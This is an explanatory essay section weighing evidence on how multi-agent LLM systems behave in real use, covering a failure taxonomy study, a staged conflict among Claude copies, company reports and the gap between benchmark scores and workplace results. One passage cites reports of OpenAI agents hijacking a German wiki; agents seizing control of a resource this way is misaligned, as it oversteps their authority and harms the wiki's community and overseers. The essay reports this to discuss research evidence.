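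### Records of systems at work

The Moltbook archives record agents in real use, although most of what the agents do there serves no practical purpose. There is much less evidence from multi-agent systems that do paid work.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven software frameworks that developers use. The runs cover coding, mathematics and general tasks, but they were not jobs for customers. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Human annotators agreed closely on the types (0.88, where 1 is perfect). The list can help people decide what to look for in a deployed system, but it is a poor guide to how often each failure happens in current systems, because the models tested include older ones such as GPT-4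 and Claude 3.

Companies that run agents sometimes describe problems without saying how common they are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no agreed hierarchy. One of its experiments was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in deployment, but the evidence comes from a conflict that the company staged. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none of them knew about the others at first.

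Researchers similarly can't tell from news reports how often incidents happen. Paliskara and colleagues cite reports from September 2026 that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki that spring. To estimate the rate of such hijackings, researchers would need to know how many similar groups of agents ran without incident.

Business decisions are harder still to interpret. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026), the company Every withdrew a product that gave each user a personal agent and set up one shared agent for its own staff. ClawBeat's summary attributes the change to three things. Running many separate agents was costly, few users stayed, and people habitually borrowed colleagues' specialised agents. None of these reasons concerns how well the personal agents coordinated, so the change doesn't show that a coordinator like MAMUBench's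 works better in practice.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a multi-agent system's benchmark score with the same system's later results in use. MAMUBench has no real users, the *Superminds Test* didn't include an earlier laboratory test of the agents that replied, and the company reports contain no benchmark scores. The studies therefore provide no direct support for the claim that a higher score on a multi-agent benchmark predicts better results at work.

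The closest evidence concerns one person using one model. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on its own did not predict its accuracy with a user. Groups of agents might behave differently because they can check each other's work, but they can also lose or distort a user's request as they pass it on.

Project Deal suggests how a company could make the comparison. It assigned models to people at random, so differences in the results beyond chance must come from the models. Opus, the stronger model, got better prices. But two models give only one ranking to check, and even a benchmark unrelated to bargaining would rank them correctly half the time. A convincing test would need many more systems, each with a benchmark score recorded before deployment, and an outcome that users care about, such as how often someone has to redo the work.
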